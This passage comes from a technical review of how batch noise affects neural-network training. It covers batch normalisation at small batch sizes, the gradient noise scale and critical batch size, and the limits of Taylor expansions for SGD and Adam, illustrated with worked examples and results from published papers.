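Yan and colleagues emphasise a different cause. The gradient formula for batch normalisation contains two more batch averages, one of the gradient and one of the gradient times the output. In their measurements, these two averages were even less reliable in small batches than the mean and variance. They simplified the normalisation and replaced all the batch averages with moving averages over many batches.

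| Method, with normalisation batches of 2 | Validation error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary batch normalisation | 35.2% |
| Batch renormalisation, which corrects the mean and standard deviation with moving averages | 30.3% |
| Simplified normalisation with batch averages | 29.7% |
| The same, with moving averages in the forward calculation | 27.0% |
| The same, with moving averages in the gradient as well | 23.6% |

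The last result is almost equal to the 23.4% obtained with ordinary batches of 32. The final step, which changed only the gradient, accounts for 3.4 points. An expansion of the expected loss could not have predicted this effect, because it does not describe how much the gradient varies from one batch to the next.

The two sets of experiments are consistent, but their effects can't be added together. Using moving averages during training also brings the training activations closer to those at inference, so some of the improvement that Yan and colleagues found comes from reducing the mismatch that Wu and Johnson measured.

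### When examples in a batch resemble each other

A large batch can still be noisy if its examples are correlated. Summers and Dinneen trained a network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but drew each batch of 128 images from only four classes. Accuracy was 40.1% with ordinary batch normalisation and 70.4% with statistics calculated over groups of four images.

They also tried to correct the mismatch without retraining by mixing a little of each example's own statistics into the population statistics at inference. In the four-class experiment, this raised the accuracy of ordinary batch normalisation from 40.1% to 62.2%. On ImageNet, with ordinary random batches, the gain for an existing ResNet-152 was up to 0.6 percentage points. They had to tune the weight given to the example's own statistics on validation data, because the best value was not the natural choice of 1/B, the example's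 share of a training batch.

Object detection is another case, because the detector normalises many regions cut from the same image. Wu and Johnson trained a detector with one image per processor. Its average precision, a standard detection score, was 30.7 with population statistics and 41.5 with statistics from the regions of the test image. Batch statistics are legitimate here because a single test image supplies the whole batch.

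### Useful noise without small batches

A moderate amount of batch noise improves accuracy on new data. In Wu and Johnson's experiments, the best batch size for normalisation was between 32 and 128 images, even though every gradient used 1,024. Ghost batch normalisation makes use of this noise by splitting a large batch into smaller groups for normalisation only. Summers and Dinneen found that it raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points on Caltech-256, a small image dataset, but did not help on a dataset of house numbers where the network barely overfitted.

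Smaller groups also increase the mismatch between training and inference. To get the noise without this mismatch, Kosson and colleagues normalised with the full batch, then applied a shift and a scale calculated from a separate random group of examples. Each example therefore has little influence on its own noise, which is close to the independence Luo and colleagues assumed. The first normalisation still keeps the activations within limits.

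On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 77.1% with ordinary batch normalisation over 256 images, 78.2% with groups of 16, and 78.8% with the separate noise. The shift and the scale each helped alone and helped more together, which is consistent with the two separate parts of the penalty. On ImageNet, groups of 16 reduced accuracy from 77.4% to 76.9%, but separate noise of the same size raised it slightly to 77.6%.

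Kosson and colleagues also replaced the random groups with noise sampled from the Gaussian and chi-squared distributions that the theory predicts. In a small fully connected network, these distributions closely matched the measured noise at a group size of 32. In the convolutional network, the sampled noise helped less than noise from real groups, possibly because it was equally strong in every channel, while the real noise varied with how much each channel's activations differed between images.

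## A single step of stochastic gradient descent

Batch noise also perturbs the parameters directly, because SGD steps along the average gradient of a random batch. The size of this perturbation depends on both the learning rate and the batch size B. Smaller batches generally make the second-order approximation more accurate if the learning rate is tuned for each batch size. At a fixed learning rate, they make the approximation less accurate, and it can fail completely when B is small.

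### The expected loss after one step

For an SGD step of −ηg, where g is the batch gradient, the second-order formula with a nonzero mean gave

E[L(θ − ηg)] ≈ L − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The slope alone would lower the loss by η|G|². Curvature along the gradient adds ½η²GᵀHG to the loss, even with a noiseless gradient, and batch noise adds a further ½η²tr(HΣ)/B.

### The best learning rate and the gradient noise scale

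Progress grows with η and the two costs grow with η², so there is a best learning rate in between. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

best rate = η_max/(1 + N/B), where η_max = |G|²/GᵀHG and N = tr(HΣ)/GᵀHG.

Here η_max is the best rate for a noiseless gradient, and N is the gradient noise scale. Substituting the best rate back into the formula gives an expected improvement of

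½η_max|G|²/(1 + N/B).

At B = N, the noise and the signal contribute equally to the second-order term, and the best learning rate and the improvement are both half their noiseless values. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the improvement when B is far below N, but adds almost nothing when B is far above N.

*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari et al., 2024) mistakenly states that the best improvement occurs when B equals the noise scale N. The improvement from one step keeps rising with B and reaches half its limit at B = N.

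These results require the bracketed term in the formula to be positive. If the loss curves downward along the gradient and the batch is large, the predicted loss falls without limit as η grows, so there is no best learning rate.

Suppose that |G|² = 1, H = I and N = 1,000. Without noise, the best learning rate is 1, and the step lowers the loss by 0.5. With a batch of 10, the best rate is 1/101, and the expected decrease in loss is about 0.005. If we keep the rate at 1, the expected change in loss is −1 + ½(1 + 100), an increase of 49.5. The squared length of this batch gradient averages 101, of which 1 comes from the true gradient and 100 from noise.

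A learning rate of c times the best one gives c(2 − c) times the best improvement in expected loss. A rate 50% too high still gives three quarters of that improvement, a rate twice the best gives none, and any higher rate raises the expected loss.

### The simple noise scale

Calculating N requires the Hessian. McCandlish and colleagues avoid this by assuming that H is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the loss curves equally in every direction. The curvature then cancels, leaving the simple noise scale

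N₀ = tr(Σ)/|G|².

They call the assumption unrealistic. A diagonal H isn't enough, although Gray and colleagues state the assumption that way. An example with two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1 and a gradient of length 1, shows why. If the gradient lies in the flat direction and each gradient entry has variance 500, N₀ is 1,000 but N is 50,500. If the gradient lies in the sharp direction and the noise lies entirely in the flat one, with variance 1,000, N₀ is again 1,000 but N is only 10. The simple noise scale can therefore be far too small or far too large, depending on how the noise and the gradient line up with the curvature.

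The simple noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², takes almost no extra computation to measure. The mean squared length of a gradient from a batch of size B is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes determines both |G|² and tr(Σ). When several processors share a batch, each already calculates a small-batch gradient before they average them, so McCandlish and colleagues record the lengths before and after averaging.

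In the example above, the mean squared length is 101 at B = 10 and 11 at B = 100. Multiplying each by its batch size gives 1,010 and 1,100. These products differ by 90, as do the batch sizes, so |G|² = 90/90 = 1 and tr(Σ) = 1,010 − 10 = 1,000. But if the second measurement is 5% too low, |G|² comes out as 0.39 and the noise scale as about 2,600. If it is 10% too low, |G|² comes out negative. One therefore has to average over many batches before dividing tr(Σ) by |G|². In simulations, Gray and colleagues found that using single examples as the small batch gives the least uncertain estimate.

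### What a small batch does to the expansion

The accuracy of the expansion depends on how far the step goes. The mean squared displacement is η²(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B). If H is a multiple of the identity and the learning rate is the best one for each B, this equals

(noiseless value)/(1 + N/B).

Smaller batches then produce shorter steps. In the example with N = 1,000, a batch of 10 moves the parameters by about 0.1, compared with 1 for a noiseless gradient. If the rate were fixed at 1, the same batch would move them by about 10.

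For a quadratic loss the formula is exact at any distance, so the increase of 49.5 is real. To see what happens when the curvature changes, take a single parameter with L(θ) = −√2 cos θ, starting from θ = π/4. The slope and the curvature there are both 1, and the loss is −1. With Gaussian gradient noise of variance 1,000/B, the exact expected loss after one step is

−(cos η + sin η) exp(−500η²/B).

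| Batch size | Best rate by the formula | Change in loss at that rate, formula | Exact | Change in loss at rate 1, formula | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.91 | −0.455 | −0.347 | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.198 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 100 | 0.091 | −0.0455 | −0.0427 | +4.5 | +0.99 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | −0.00495 | −0.00491 | +49.5 | +1.00 |

With the tuned rate, the formula overstates the improvement by 31% at B = 10,000 and by less than 1% at B = 10. With the fixed rate, it already fails at B = 1,000, where it predicts no change but the loss rises. At B = 10, it predicts an increase of 49.5, although the loss never exceeds 1.41. The true average there is close to zero, as in the earlier cosine example.

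A fixed learning rate does no harm if it is low enough for the smallest batch in use. At a rate of 0.1 in this example, the formula predicts that loss will increase only for batches of 52 or fewer examples.

Skewed noise limits how much the approximation improves at small batch sizes. When B is much smaller than N, the best learning rate η is nearly proportional to B. The third-derivative term contains η³κ₃/B², where κ₃ is the third cumulant of a single example's gradient, so at this rate it is also nearly proportional to B. The gain scales the same way, so the relative error from skewness stops shrinking as B decreases. If the noise in the cosine example were exponential instead of Gaussian, skewness alone would add an error of about 2% of the gain at every small batch size.

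Unequal curvature adds a complication. The second-order term itself always falls by the factor 1 + N/B when the rate is tuned, whatever the Hessian. The mean squared displacement, however, is its noiseless value multiplied by

(1 + N₀/B)/(1 + N/B)².

In the example with N₀ = 1,000 and N = 10, this factor is about 25 at B = 10. The noise lies in a nearly flat direction and barely affects the formula, which therefore gives a high learning rate and a long step. If the loss curves upward further out in that direction, the expansion can fail even at the tuned rate. This can't happen when N₀ and N are similar.

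### From one step to a whole training run

McCandlish and colleagues extend the one-step result to whole runs by counting. Making the progress of one noiseless step takes 1 + N/B steps with batches of B, and therefore B + N examples. If N stays constant, adding this up over training gives

(steps/minimum steps − 1) × (examples/minimum examples − 1) = 1.

Training needs the minimum number of steps when batches are very large and the minimum number of examples when they are very small. Both minimums are estimated by fitting this curve to training runs. The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps, and in theory it equals N, suitably averaged over the run.

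For example, suppose N = 1,000 and training requires at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 million examples. A batch of 100 needs 110,000 steps and 11 million examples, while a batch of 10,000 needs 11,000 steps and 110 million examples. At the critical batch size of 1,000, training takes 20,000 steps and 20 million examples, twice the minimum of each.

"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" (2018) tested both the single-step and the whole-run predictions. One experiment used a network that classified house numbers from the SVHN dataset. It computed gradients from batches of various sizes, and a line search along each gradient found the point of lowest loss. Early in training, small batches gave nearly all the available improvement, but later only larger batches did. Fitting the formula to these improvements gave an estimate of N without calculating a Hessian. This estimate predicted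 the critical batch size better than N₀ did.

The best constant learning rate reported for the SVHN network also followed the predicted shape. It was roughly 0.27B/(96 + B), which is the best-rate formula with η_max = 0.27 and N = 96.

For the other tasks, they compared the critical batch size only with N₀. They trained each network at many batch sizes and tuned the learning rate for each one.

| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Noise scale divided by critical batch size |
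|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN classification | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
| MNIST classification | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10 classification | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet classification | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Billion Word language model, in tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Dota 1v1 game player, in frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| SVHN variational autoencoder | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| SVHN autoencoder | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |

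The critical batch size varies by a factor of 75,000 across these tasks, and the noise scale clearly follows it. McCandlish and colleagues describe the agreement as correct to an order of magnitude, but the error is larger for the two autoencoders, which learn to reproduce images. Their noise scale is too low by a factor of 20. McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for the differences between tasks, so someone choosing a batch size for a new kind of task would not know whether the noise scale is likely to be too high or too low.

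### The caveats in the original paper

McCandlish and colleagues list six reasons why the theory might not describe real training:

- The formula looks only one step ahead, and the step that lowers the loss most now may not be best for the whole run.
- When the loss is much more sharply curved in some directions than in others, parameters oscillate in the sharp directions, so the predicted improvement does not match actual progress.
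- The simple noise scale ignores these differences in curvature.
- Practitioners rarely use exactly the best learning rate, and the measured noise scale depends on the rate they do use.
- The expansion omits third-order terms, which could come from the shape of the loss or from the distribution of the gradients. They suspect that this matters less than the simple noise scale or an imperfect learning rate, because updates are often small.
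- The theory concerns the training loss and makes no prediction about performance on new data.

Their own measurements show that the first two caveats matter. In two quite different networks, the average update settled at about twice the length that would have minimised the loss along its direction. Under the quadratic approximation, a step that long would not reduce the loss, but both networks were still learning. The likely reason is that sharp directions dominate each update and the parameters oscillate along them, while making slower progress in flatter directions.

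They also report that choosing each step by searching along an accurate gradient for the lowest loss works well at first, but after a few steps the steps become very short and training nearly stalls.

Mutschler and Zell found the same factor of two in *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective* (2021). They trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on 8% of CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with batches of 128. At every step, they measured the loss on all the training data at 167 points along the line of the update. Steps with a learning rate of 0.05 landed almost exactly where the loss along the line was lowest, but a learning rate of 0.1 trained the network best.

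So the whole-run curve can fit well even when the one-step formula describes each step poorly. If steps overshoot by the same factor at every batch size, and that factor is below two, the relative speeds of different batch sizes don't change. The curve also has only two free constants, with the number of steps equal to one constant plus the other divided by B. Other mechanisms could produce that shape, so a good fit is weak evidence for the Taylor expansion behind it.

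### The noise scale depends on the learning rate

The noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², depends on the learning rate as well as on the network and its data. With a lower learning rate, the parameters settle closer to a minimum, where the overall gradient is smaller but the gradients of single examples still vary about as much as before, so the noise scale rises.

To test this, McCandlish and colleagues reduced η/B by a factor of 16 in the middle of training, either by lowering the learning rate, by enlarging the batch or by changing both. In every case N₀ rose by a factor of about 16, and it returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment on a language model with 111 million parameters. Lowering the learning rate again raised the noise scale as predicted, but changing the batch size did not have the predicted effect.

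This means one has to tune the learning rate before measuring the noise scale. A learning rate that is too low makes large batches look more useful than they are.

### Language models

GPT-3's developers used the noise scale to help choose their batch size. Later measurements on language models have been less favourable to the noise scale. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly for the OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They resumed training from many saved checkpoints, trying several batch sizes from each one for 2 billion tokens (word fragments). When they multiplied the batch size by k, they multiplied the learning rate by √k, the usual rule for Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose final loss was at most 0.01 higher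 than that of any smaller one.

For both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. It followed a similar pattern over training for the smaller model, but not for the larger one. The noise scale estimates used batches of 1 and 64 documents and were averaged over 4,096 batches, so measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

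They then used their direct measurements to train a new 1-billion-parameter model, starting with batches of 1,024 documents and doubling the batch size twice. This took 43% fewer steps than keeping the batch at 1,024 and reached a slightly lower loss, 2.543 compared with 2.549. A constant batch of 4,096 took 75% fewer steps and reached 2.551. Because the losses are so close, the experiment mainly shows that large batches were safe for most of this run, and it hardly tests the exact values of the critical batch size.

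Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, compared different kinds of tasks under similar conditions. Their dataset contains noise-scale measurements from 433 training runs:

| Task | Network | Runs | Simple noise scale compared with critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 180 | Too high |
| Language modelling on FineWeb | GPT-style Transformer | 178 | Too low |
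| Image generation on ImageNet | Diffusion Transformer | 75 | Too low |

The networks had between 11 million and 1 billion parameters. For each batch size, Aach and colleagues kept the learning rate that reached a given loss with the fewest examples. They ran most settings with one random seed. When they repeated the image classification runs with a second seed, the noise scale was almost identical, while the critical batch size changed by a small factor.

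The pattern broadly matches the 2018 results, where the noise scale was too high for image classifiers and too low for autoencoders. It was slightly too high for the 2018 language model, but that model was a much older kind of network. Aach and colleagues also found the noise scale too low for language models, but not by several orders of magnitude.

### Different definitions of the critical batch size

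Part of the disagreement arises because researchers define "critical" batch size differently. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the most efficient batch size and allows 20% more steps than perfect scaling would require. OpenGNS allows the same 20% but starts from the smallest batch size tested. *Time Transfer* (Filatov, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) uses the batch size at which the best learning rate for Adam peaks.

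We can compare these definitions using the whole-run curve. If the noise scale N is constant, training with batch size B takes 1 + B/N times the minimum number of examples.

| Source | Definition | Value if the one-step theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| McCandlish and colleagues | Twice the minimum number of examples | N |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20% more than the most efficient batch size B₀ needs | 0.2N + 1.2B₀ |
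| Aach and colleagues | 20% more than the smallest tested batch size B₁ needs | 0.2N + 1.2B₁ |
| Filatov and colleagues | Peak of the best learning rate | N, according to a theory for Adam |
| Merrill and colleagues | Loss at most 0.01 worse after 2 billion tokens | No fixed multiple of N |

If the smallest batch is tiny compared with N, an accurate noise scale would appear five times too high in OpenGNS. The overestimate for image classification is therefore not necessarily evidence against the theory. Aach and colleagues report that this gap largely closes when they allow an overhead of 50%, which they equate with the 2018 definition. However, if they calculated the 50% overhead in the same way as the 20% overhead, it corresponds to only half the 2018 critical batch size, which allows an overhead of 100%.

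The underestimate for generative models is more serious, because the definition should make the noise scale look too high. Aach and colleagues allow an overhead of only 10%, at which an accurate noise scale would look ten times too high, yet they still find the noise scale too low.

Merrill and colleagues use a looser test. If the loss falls by less than 0.01 over 2 billion tokens, as it may late in a long run, a batch size passes the test even if it makes no progress. Aach and colleagues suggest that the test measures something closer to the largest batch that does not break training. That could account for some of the difference of several orders of magnitude, though nobody has recalculated the OLMo results under the 2018 definition to find out how much.

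The definitions also affect what the critical batch size seems to depend on. With training data fixed at 3 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly changed between models of 85 million and 1.2 billion parameters. With model size fixed, it grew with the amount of data. Filatov and colleagues likewise found that it grew roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens and did not clearly depend on network width. In OpenGNS, by contrast, models of different sizes have similar noise scales and critical batch sizes at the same loss. These patterns can't both hold exactly, because a larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data.

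### Is the Taylor expansion to blame?

Uneven curvature could make N₀ very different from N even if the loss were exactly quadratic, so a wrong noise scale does not show that the second-order approximation has failed. The derivation also assumes plain SGD, but every OpenGNS run used AdamW, and the noise-scale measurements use gradients before the optimiser rescales them.

The 2018 experiments on SVHN give some idea of how much these two assumptions matter. With SGD, the noise scale from the line searches, which accounts for curvature, was closer to the critical batch size than the simple noise scale was. With Adam on the same task, the simple noise scale was very accurate. So the identity assumption caused part of the error with SGD, and changing the optimiser changed the relationship between the simple noise scale and the critical batch size.

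For the generative models there is no such comparison, because neither Merrill and colleagues nor Aach and colleagues measured the version that includes the Hessian. Aach and colleagues suggest that uneven curvature causes the underestimate, since a few tokens are very common in text and most are rare, which is known to make the curvature uneven. This is plausible, but the optimiser could also explain the underestimate. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns diminish, not as an exact estimator.

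To test the expansion itself, one has to measure the loss along actual steps, as Mutschler and Zell did. The full loss was close to a parabola along nearly all of their 10,000 lines, though its shape varied more during the first few steps. This is good evidence for the second-order approximation over the length of a single update, at least for small image classifiers trained with a batch size of 128. They also reused the same lines to estimate the effect of other batch sizes, and found that a fixed learning rate did worse with smaller batches. This result is only suggestive, because the parameters would have followed a different path with a different batch size.

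In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a quadratic approximation more stringently, on a language model with 150 million parameters. They replaced the loss with a quadratic around a saved checkpoint, continued training on the quadratic, and evaluated the resulting parameters on the true loss. When they started 80% of the way through training, the predicted decrease in loss stayed within 10% of the real one for another 5.5% of the training data (about 160,000 steps) with batches of one sequence, and for 6.5% (about 190 steps) with batches of 1,024.

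Starting from checkpoints in the first half of training, the quadratic approximation usually failed within 2% of the data. This doesn't show that it fails for a single step, because with batches of one sequence, even 0.3% of the data is nearly 9,000 steps. The approximation also used the Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the part of the Hessian that can be negative, so the early failures may come partly from the missing curvature rather than from higher-order terms.

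## Adam and other optimisers that rescale the gradient

SGD multiplies the batch gradient by the learning rate, so its average step equals the noiseless step at any batch size, and only the loss needs expanding. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size. Its step is therefore a non-linear function of the noisy gradient, and batch noise changes the average step as well as scattering it. Finding the change takes a second expansion, in which the quantity that must be small is

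λⱼ = Σⱼⱼ/(BGⱼ²).

This is the noise-to-signal ratio of parameter j, the variance of its batch gradient divided by the square of its noiseless gradient. It doesn't contain the learning rate, so taking smaller steps doesn't make this expansion more accurate, although it does make the expansion of the loss more accurate.

### The sign of a noisy gradient

The simplest optimiser of this kind moves every parameter by η in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Adam does exactly this if we switch off its running averages.

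Suppose one entry of the gradient has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 across examples, so λ = 100/B, and suppose the batch average is Gaussian. With a single example, the sign is wrong almost half the time, and the average sign is only 0.08. The sign function is flat on both sides of zero, so at 0.1 its value is 1 and all its derivatives are zero. A Taylor expansion around the true gradient therefore gives an average sign of 1 at every order and for every batch size.

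With its usual settings, Adam averages the squared gradient over about a thousand steps. If the parameters barely move in that time, the average is close to Gⱼ² + Σⱼⱼ/B, and Adam's average step, in units of η, is 1/√(1 + λ). The second-order approximation to this is 1 − λ/2.

| Batch size | λ | Average sign, exact | Average sign, Taylor | Adam's average step, exact | Adam's average step, second order |
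|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.10 | −49 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.45 | −1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.875 |

The series in λ for Adam diverges when λ exceeds 1, which here means batches smaller than 100. The series for the sign converges, but to the wrong number. Its error shrinks exponentially as B grows, faster than any power of 1/B, so no number of extra terms would reveal it.

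### Averaging exactly instead

In *Surge Phenomenon in Optimal Learning Rate and Batch Size Scaling*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) keep the quadratic approximation of the loss but calculate the average sign exactly. For Gaussian noise, this average is eᵢ = erf(√(B/2) Gᵢ/σᵢ), where σᵢ is the per-example standard deviation and erf is the error function. The exact signs in the table come from this formula.

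The square of a sign is always 1, so the diagonal of the Hessian costs the same at every batch size. The best learning rate is

Σ eᵢGᵢ / (Σ Hᵢᵢ + Σ eᵢeⱼHᵢⱼ),

where the last sum runs over pairs of different parameters. Larger batches make the signs more reliable, which raises the numerator. They also make the parameters move together more consistently, and if that combined movement meets upward curvature, the denominator rises too.

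For example, suppose every parameter has the gradient statistics above and the same diagonal curvature, and the off-diagonal entries of H add up to nine times the diagonal ones. The best rate is then proportional to e/(1 + 9e²). It peaks at e = 1/3, for a batch of about 19, and then falls by 40% towards its limit for very large batches. With a diagonal Hessian, the best rate keeps rising with batch size.

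For small batches, Li and colleagues derive a curve with this shape. The best learning rate first grows like √B, whereas for SGD it grows like B. It then peaks, and falls to 80% of its maximum at four times the peak batch size. They identify the peak batch size with the gradient noise scale because the best improvement in loss again has the form 1/(1 + constant/B). But the constants differ. In the example, their formula gives 17, while the noise scale N for SGD is 10.

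The derivation also treats the gradient signs of different parameters as independent. If the noise were perfectly correlated, all the signs in the example would flip together, the denominator would be the same at every batch size, and the peak would disappear. Gradient noise in real networks is correlated to some extent, so the peak may be flatter than the theory suggests.

They tested the curve on two image classifiers and two language models. After each network reached a chosen loss, they searched a grid for the learning rate that lowered the loss most over the next 10 to 300 steps. They estimated the batch size at the peak from the numbers of steps and examples needed to reach that loss, and fitted only the peak's height to the best rates. The best rate generally decreased at batch sizes above the estimated peak, and for ResNet-18 the peak moved to larger batches as training progressed.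 But for the small language model DistilGPT2, an older formula with no peak also fitted well.

### Noise scales for sign and spectral updates

A bound can also replace the expansion. Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales*, bound the progress of a sign update from below and obtain the noise scale

N₁ = (Σσᵢ)²/(Σ|Gᵢ|)².

They do the same for spectral updates, which set the non-zero singular values of a gradient matrix to 1. The optimiser Muon approximates such an update. Here, sums of singular values replace sums of absolute values.

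In the one-parameter example, the lower bound on the average sign is 1 − √(N₁/B), with N₁ = 100. This gives −9, −1, 0 and 0.5 for the four batch sizes in the table. The bound holds at every batch size, unlike the Taylor series, but it is far below the true average. At B = N₁ it guarantees no progress, although 84% of the signs are correct. Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and set the batch size to a tuned multiple of N₁ that they update during training.

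They tested this on a 160-million-parameter language model with ten random seeds. With Muon, the matched noise scale gave a final loss of 3.306, compared with 3.318 for the ordinary noise scale and 3.304 for a constant batch of 64. The matched scale needed about two thirds fewer steps to reach the constant-batch run's lowest loss. It also beat the ordinary scale with the other four optimisers they tried, including AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

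The method did less well with AdamW on a 1-billion-parameter model, where the loss was 2.802, compared with 2.770 for a constant batch of 256. Naganuma and colleagues treat the running averages in AdamW and Muon, and Hessians that are not close to the identity, as open problems. Because they tuned the multiplier, their experiments show that N₁ tracks changes in the useful batch size but provide little evidence about whether its absolute value is right.

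### Removing Adam's memory

Adam's running averages make each step depend on gradients from earlier points. Adam weights a gradient from k steps ago in proportion to β₁ᵏ in the average gradient and β₂ᵏ in the average squared gradient. The weighted average ages of the gradients in these two averages are A₁ = β₁/(1 − β₁) and A₂ = β₂/(1 − β₂). With the default values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, these are 9 and 999 steps.

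In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) ask whether this memory steers training towards flat or sharp regions of the loss. They first remove the memory by treating all past gradients as if they had been computed at the current point, and then add a correction. If the average step is −ηu, then k steps ago the parameters were at about θ + kηu, and the gradient there was about G + kηHu. The correction is therefore an expansion in the learning rate, related to the modified losses for plain gradient descent. With β₁ and β₂ fixed, the memoryless version stays within a constant times η² of Adam for a number of steps proportional to 1/η.

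Without batch noise, the correction for parameter j is

(A₁ − A₂) ∂ⱼ‖G‖₁,

apart from a division by |Gⱼ|. Here ‖G‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It serves as a measure of sharpness because, to first order, the loss can rise by at most ρ‖G‖₁ if each parameter moves by at most ρ. A positive coefficient steers training towards lower sharpness. With the default settings the coefficient is 9 − 999 = −990, so Adam's memory favours sharper regions.

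Next they expand the correction to second order in the batch noise and average over all the orders in which training could draw the examples. This adds five terms proportional to 1/B:

- Two contain the ratios λⱼ, and Cattaneo and Shigida keep them.
- Two have very small coefficients, and they drop them.
- One depends on how the noise variance changes as the parameters move. They argue that it favours neither flat nor sharp regions, and drop it too.

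Finally, they replace every λⱼ with N₀/B, where N₀ is the simple noise scale. For β₂ close to 1, the coefficient is then approximately

A₁ − A₂ + (2A₂ − A₁)N₀/B.

Raising β₂ raises A₂, which is now multiplied by 2N₀/B − 1. A larger β₂ therefore favours sharper regions when the batch size is well above 2N₀ and flatter ones when it is well below. They advise setting β₁ = β₂ for large batches and keeping the usual β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 for small ones.

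### Is the predicted direction reliable?

Cattaneo and Shigida acknowledge that a second-order expansion may not be enough for very small batches, and they claim to predict only the direction of the effect, not its size. But the small-batch prediction needs λ to be well above 0.5, and the series for Adam's average step already diverges at λ = 1. A truncated series can get the sign of the effect wrong as well as its size, as the −49 in the table above shows.

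For β₂ close to 1, the direction can be checked without expanding in λ. Give every parameter the same λ and hold the noise variance constant. The average squared gradient is then close to Gⱼ²(1 + λ), and the average step is sign(Gⱼ)/√(1 + λ). Putting the older gradients G + kηHu into Adam's numerator and denominator and keeping terms of first order in η gives the coefficient

[A₁ − A₂/(1 + λ)]/(1 + λ).

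Expanding this expression to first order in λ, which is second order in the noise, gives Cattaneo and Shigida's approximate coefficient. The table compares that coefficient with the full expression.

| Batch size | λ | Second order, β₂ = 0.99 | Second order, β₂ = 0.999 | Full, β₂ = 0.99 | Full, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10N₀ | 0.1 | −71 | −791 | −74 | −817 |
| 2N₀ | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | −38 | −438 |
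| N₀ | 1 | 99 | 999 | −20 | −245 |
| N₀/10 | 10 | 1,799 | 18,902 | 0 | −7 |

At B = 10N₀, the expansion and the full expression agree to within a few per cent. At smaller batches, batch noise weakens the pull towards sharp regions in the full expression, but the larger β₂ still has the lower coefficient, so there is no reversal. In the full expression, A₂ has the factor −1/(1 + λ)², which is always negative. The expansion replaces this factor with −(1 − 2λ), which changes sign at λ = 0.5, so in this simplified setting the predicted reversal comes from the truncation.

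Real training could still have a reversal, because the calculation leaves out changes in the noise variance. These could matter, since the term for them also has a large coefficient. The argument for dropping that term relies on batch gradients mostly having the same signs as the noiseless gradient, which is false for small batches. If the variance stays proportional to Gⱼ², the coefficient becomes (A₁ − A₂)/(1 + λ) and there is again no reversal, but other patterns of change could give a different result. The calculation also doesn't cover β₂ near 0.9, where the denominator itself is noisy.

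Using one noise scale for all parameters also hides parameters whose gradients are small relative to their noise. Suppose two parameters have gradients of 1 and 0.01, each with a per-example variance of 1. The simple noise scale is about 2, so a batch of 100 seems large enough, but λ for the second parameter is 100 at that batch size.

### What the experiments show

Cattaneo and Shigida first trained a transformer with about 55 million parameters on the small WikiText-2 corpus until it overfitted. They kept β₁ at 0.9, varied β₂ at many batch sizes and three learning rates, and recorded the lowest validation perplexity of each run. A larger β₂ mostly lowered this perplexity when batches were small, but the effect gradually reversed as batches grew. They also measured sharpness directly at batch sizes of 64 and 4,096.

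In the second experiment, they trained a Llama-style model with 280 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens, without repeating any data. One set of runs used batches of 64 sequences for 96,000 steps and the other used batches of 1,024 for 6,000 steps. They measured loss, sharpness and ‖G‖₁ on 1,024 validation sequences, and again found that the effect of β₂ reversed between the two batch sizes.

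The directional claim holds in both settings, and it agrees with the advice that *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* drew from its hyperparameter sweeps. The experiments are weaker evidence for the explanation, because two batch sizes a factor of 16 apart cannot show that the reversal happens near 2N₀, and the change on WikiText-2 is gradual where the theory predicts an abrupt one.

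The pattern may have a simpler explanation. If Adam works best when it averages squared gradients over a certain number of examples, smaller batches need a memory of more steps and therefore a larger β₂. A β₂ of 0.999 with batches of 64 covers about as many examples as 0.984 with batches of 1,024. Neither experiment separates this explanation from an effect of batch noise on Adam's memory.

### Starting from the noisy end

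When λ is large, expanding in 1/λ makes more sense. In the sign example, the leading term for small batches is 0.08√B. It is almost exact at B = 1 and 4% too high at B = 25, but it gives an impossible 1.6 at B = 400.

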